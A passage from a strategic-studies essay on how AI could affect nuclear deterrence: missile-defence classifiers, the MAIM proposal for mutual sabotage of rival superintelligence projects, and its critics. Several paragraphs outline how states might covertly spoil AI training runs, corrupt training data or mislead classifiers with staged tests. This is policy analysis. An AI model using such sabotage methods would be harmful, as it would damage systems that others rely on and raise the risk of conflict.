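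Winter-Levy expects AI to help predict trajectories, distinguish warheads from decoys and perhaps design lighter interceptors. Suppose 20 Chinese warheads survive a first strike and each travels with nine decoys. A defence that cannot tell them apart and fires four interceptors at every object needs 800 interceptors. A classifier that recognises 95% of the warheads and dismisses 90% of the decoys would cut the targets from 200 to 37 and the interceptors needed to 148. But it would misclassify one warhead as a decoy, and that warhead would get through. At the success rate Pimpale gives for current American interceptors, one of the other 19 would probably get through too. About two warheads would therefore land, compared with about one if the defence fired at everything.

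The classifier would also have to learn what Chinese decoys look like. Winter-Levy points out that rivals have strong reasons to hide this, and that they could alter their missile tests to mislead any AI system that learned from them. A state could carry out this sabotage on its own test range, without breaking into anything.

Even an imperfect missile defense could alarm China. Most academic strategists think a surviving tenth of China's arsenal would be enough to deter the United States. But Winter-Levy notes that American policy has long aimed to limit the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Chinese planners have to consider that an American president who expected the smaller loss might take more risks in a crisis.

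President Trump ordered work on a national missile shield in January 2025. That May he said the shield, now named Golden Dome, would cost $175 billion and be ready in about three years. The plan includes interceptors in orbit. Winter-Levy cited a cost of around $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's ICBMs but not Russia's. In June 2026 Pimpale described the United States as already pursuing these orbital interceptors. He compared a system of tens of thousands of them to Brilliant Pebbles, a 1980s plan that Washington abandoned because of its cost. He expects AI to remove that obstacle.

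Russia and China condemned the project in a joint statement in May 2025, calling it deeply destabilising. After Trump's announcement later that month, China's foreign ministry urged the United States to give it up. The Kremlin's spokesman was milder, saying that the decision belonged to the United States but that the project was also a reason to resume talks on strategic stability. Russia has responded militarily to American missile defence by developing weapons that can evade it. The Soviet Union and the United States had agreed to limit their missile defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States left in 2002.

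Decades of disputes over missile defence have produced protests, a treaty and new weapons, but no known attack on an American programme. This counts against expecting violence over narrow AI, because missile defence is easier to see than any detection software and threatens more of China's deterrent than submarine finding does. An attack on orbital interceptors might be more likely, since destroying one would kill nobody. However, as with radar satellites, an attacker would have to act before there were too many to disable.

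### The argument for MAIM

Hendrycks and colleagues are most concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They argue that a state racing to build it would threaten its rivals whether or not it kept control of the AI, since losing control would endanger everyone and keeping it could let the state dominate everyone else. Its rivals would therefore try to disable the project, and because sabotage is fairly easy, any state that races to build superintelligence should expect to fail. They think this situation, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, already exists.

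Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly serious actions. A state would start by spying on the rival's AI developers. It could then use insiders or hackers to corrupt training data or quietly spoil a training run. Because training results are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, the developer might blame the failure on bad luck. The next step would be an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, followed by a physical attack, though Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. The most serious step would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI.

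The developer could put its computers underground to protect them, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and insiders and hackers could still get in. They want states to agree not to fortify data centres, much as the 1972 treaty kept both superpowers exposed to each other's missiles. They also propose building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections, so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service.

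### Observability, thresholds and escalation

For MAIM to work, each side has to know how advanced the other's AI is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that chips and data centres are poor measures of progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model built at much lower cost than leading American ones, partly through better algorithms. Washington could also overestimate China's progress, for example by fearing a breakthrough when China was stockpiling chips only for a national cloud computing service.

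Fast progress makes this worse. If AI research sped up tenfold and a rival's spies took three months to confirm it, by then the leader would have made as much progress as it used to make in two and a half years. Each side might also attack first because it feared that the other was about to attack its project. Spying could add to the tension, because watching a laboratory looks much like stealing its secrets.

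Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible. He sees no obvious threshold at which a government should attack, and argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other country without nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence first might also be able to block the attack. He adds that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, because it requires both sides to be ready to strike first, while peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to gain from doing so.

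The existence of hundreds of sites is a strong objection to bombing but a weaker one to covert sabotage, which might need to reach only one training run at a time.

Mazarr also expects AI to advance gradually and unevenly, without giving either side a single moment of total advantage. Most reports he has seen suggest that Chinese experts agree. He proposes that both governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make their own harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes using resilience to deter conflict over AI.

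Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world of mutual sabotage and medium if governments keep regulating AI lightly. They also point out that mutual sabotage would require AI laboratories to have enough security to keep terrorists from stealing their models, but little enough that rival governments could still observe and sabotage them.

### Does MAIM apply to narrow systems?

Hendrycks and colleagues list transparent oceans, the tracking of mobile launchers and complete missile defence among the capabilities AI might make possible. But MAIM is a plan for stopping the AI that might invent them. Applying it to a sonar classifier or a launcher-tracking system changes several parts of the argument.

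Narrow AI that threatens second-strike forces raises the same fear of domination as more general AI, since a state that lost its deterrent would have to give way to its rival. It mostly does not raise the fear of losing control, because a sonar classifier cannot redesign itself or run a country's economy. The developer's own allies and citizens would therefore have less reason to tolerate sabotage.

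Sabotaging the software would also be harder, because a narrow classifier probably needs far less computing than a leading general model, so its developers could train it at many ordinary sites. The sensors are more exposed, and there may be too few of them for Mazarr's objection about hundreds of targets to apply. Attacking a military sensor would also be less likely to cut off hospitals and banks than attacking a commercial data centre.

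Thresholds might be easier to set. A government could declare that it would not accept a rival having more than, say, 50 radar satellites that can track vehicles, and everyone could count them. But as with a treaty limit, the rival could stay within that number and improve the software instead.

### Narrow detectors or automated research?

Pimpale's account of how a state could lose its deterrent depends mainly on AI making military hardware cheap. He cites a 2021 index that puts aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI. He argues that defence products should benefit even more, because much of their cost comes from paperwork and from staff with security clearances, whereas the government could clear an AI system once and run as many copies as it liked. He does not assume any progress in robotics. However, the index estimates how much of an industry's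 work AI could affect, which is weak evidence of how far its prices would fall.

If China corrupted the classifier for a huge American radar constellation built this way, American AI capable of doing most of an aerospace company's work could probably write a replacement quickly. If China instead set American general AI back by several years, the satellites would remain expensive, perhaps several billion dollars each on MacDonald's estimate. A saboteur who accepted Pimpale's forecast would therefore target general AI. Pimpale describes the AI gap as the root cause and warns that sabotage works only before the leader has trained systems capable of doing the research.

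Narrow AI software matters more where the sensors already exist. According to Pimpale, the first satellite of a new American radar constellation is due to launch in 2028, so the constellation does not depend on automated research. Better software for those satellites would be a narrow-AI threat to Chinese launchers. For tracking submarines, the missing sensors are a greater obstacle than the software, and for missile defence, the interceptors are a greater obstacle.

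The AI threat to command networks is the one least accurately described as narrow. Pimpale's example of AI that could help confuse warning systems is Anthropic's Mythos, a general model that proved good at finding software flaws. China could not remove this threat by sabotaging a specialised hacking project, because the next general model would have the same ability.

### Do second-strike threats come first?

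Threats to a state's ability to retaliate should rank first, mainly because that ability protects the state against its rival's other advantages. Winter-Levy pointed out that the United States and South Korea can force North Korea to do very little, even though their combined economy is about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. Sanctions, cyber operations and propaganda also have a poor record against nuclear-armed states. An American weapon that could black out China's cities would still be dangerous to use as long as China could retaliate. On this view, states fear general AI partly because it could take away their deterrent.

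But none of the three capabilities would remove China's deterrent by itself, and China could counter two of them fairly cheaply. Leaders may also doubt that a rival would use such an advantage. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years after 1945 and did not attack the Soviet Union, although even the usually pacifist philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive strikes. In the past, governments with vulnerable forces mostly hid them better or built more.

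The ranking also depends on whether missile defence counts as a threat to the second strike. Lalwani and Winter-Levy treat it as one of three ways to undo a second strike. If it counts, there is a good case for ranking threats to the second strike first among narrow AI capabilities. If the category covers only finding submarines, tracking launchers and penetrating command systems, missile defence is at least as likely as any of them to trigger a preventive attack. General AI ranks above them all, because a rival would lose more from it and an attack would have a better target.

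### Sabotage is more likely than strikes

Covert sabotage is plausible against several of these capabilities, most of all general AI. A government could hide it among ordinary technical failures and stop if the risk became too great. Against narrow detectors, it would probably begin with deception, such as staging misleading missile tests, because this takes few resources and gives the victim no clear reason to retaliate. It might then tamper with sensors outside the rival's territory. Against AI that can penetrate command networks, it would have to break into the rival's cyber units, which intelligence services would presumably try to do anyway.

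Open strikes on another nuclear power's AI projects are much less likely in peacetime. General AI may be the best target for sabotage, but its data centres are mostly on the owner's home territory, where bombing them would be an act of war. Satellites, drones and seabed sensors are easier to attack without killing anyone.

States have already struck data centres in wartime. *Clouds of war* (2026), by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, reports that drones targeted three Amazon data centres in the Gulf on 1 March 2026, in the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) attributes the strikes to Iran and places two of the sites in the United Arab Emirates. UNIDIR found no public information on whether the centres were supporting military operations.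 It notes that data centres are hard to hide and very expensive to defend, and that armed forces may rely on ones in neutral countries, which could draw those countries into a war.

The Gulf strikes show that a state will attack computing sites owned by a company from a nuclear-armed country. But fighting was already under way, the sites were outside the United States, and there is no sign that Iran was trying to prevent a future AI breakthrough.

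A war over Taiwan would give China a more immediate reason to strike American detection systems, because the satellites and undersea sensors that might find its nuclear forces could also guide attacks on its ships and conventional missile launchers. China would want to destroy these systems even if it felt sure of its deterrent, and fear of losing that deterrent would make it more willing to strike them early.
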